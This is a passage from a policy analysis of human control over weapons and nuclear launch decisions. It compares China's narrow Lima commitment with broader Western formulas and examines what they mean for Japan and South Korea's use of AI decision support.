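Getting the content right first seems more important than making it legally binding. A state can turn a good political text into law later, at home or in a protocol, but a narrow treaty may settle the matter for decades and let governments claim they have dealt with it. The usual counterexample is the blinding laser protocol, which was narrow and still appears to have worked, but it banned a weapon that some armies had begun to develop, which China's proposed ban probably would not.

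In 2028, any Chinese offer to accept a protocol should be judged by whether China has dropped the requirement that a weapon meet all five conditions. One test for Japan and South Korea that year would be whether they defend "human" control in the text when their main ally, the United States, tries to dilute it. Voting for negotiations in New York carries little risk for them while the CCW in Geneva still needs Russian and American consent.

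### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Xi Jinping and the American president, Joe Biden, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the narrowest promise about human control, and the one that China has made most directly to a rival. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022, when they said they would keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

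That broader sentence later appeared in the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration but not in the November version. The Seoul Blueprint, issued at South Korea's summit in September 2024, included it again. China did not endorse the Blueprint but agreed to the shorter Lima formula two months later.

The Lima formula requires a human to make the decision, while the longer formula also requires human control over what leads to it. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports that missiles are probably on their way. A leader with ten minutes to decide reads the report and orders a launch. This would satisfy the Lima formula because a human made the decision. Under the longer formula, people would also have to control the warning itself, because it is the main basis for the decision. The leader faces the same problem as an officer given a list of targets by a decision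 support system, but has less time and no chance to correct a mistake.

China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, if it holds in a crisis, gives its leaders less reason to act on a computer's warning alone. But the American defence department believes that China is building the ability to launch on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. The more China relies on that ability, the less protection the shorter formula would offer.

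A statement by two leaders also cannot be enforced. Neither side gave the other any way to see how its command system works, and Biden left office nine weeks later. The statement is valuable mostly because it is on record. An official in either country who proposed letting software launch a missile would be contradicting a president in public, and probably no delegation would defend the idea openly in Geneva.

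Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and, as parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have promised not to acquire any. When they endorsed the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons, they were mainly asking something of other states. The sentence might still apply to them through the word "informing", since both rely on American nuclear protection and monitor North Korean launches with radars and intelligence staff. If a Japanese or South Korean program mislabelled a test as an attack and passed on that assessment, it could inform an American decision.

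The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons does not cover South Korea's most dangerous use of AI. A Kill Chain strike would use conventional missiles against North Korean nuclear ones, so no text on the use of nuclear weapons requires a person to approve it. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 under which it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its command system. South Korean software that recommended the wrong target could therefore help to start a nuclear war without anyone breaking the promise.
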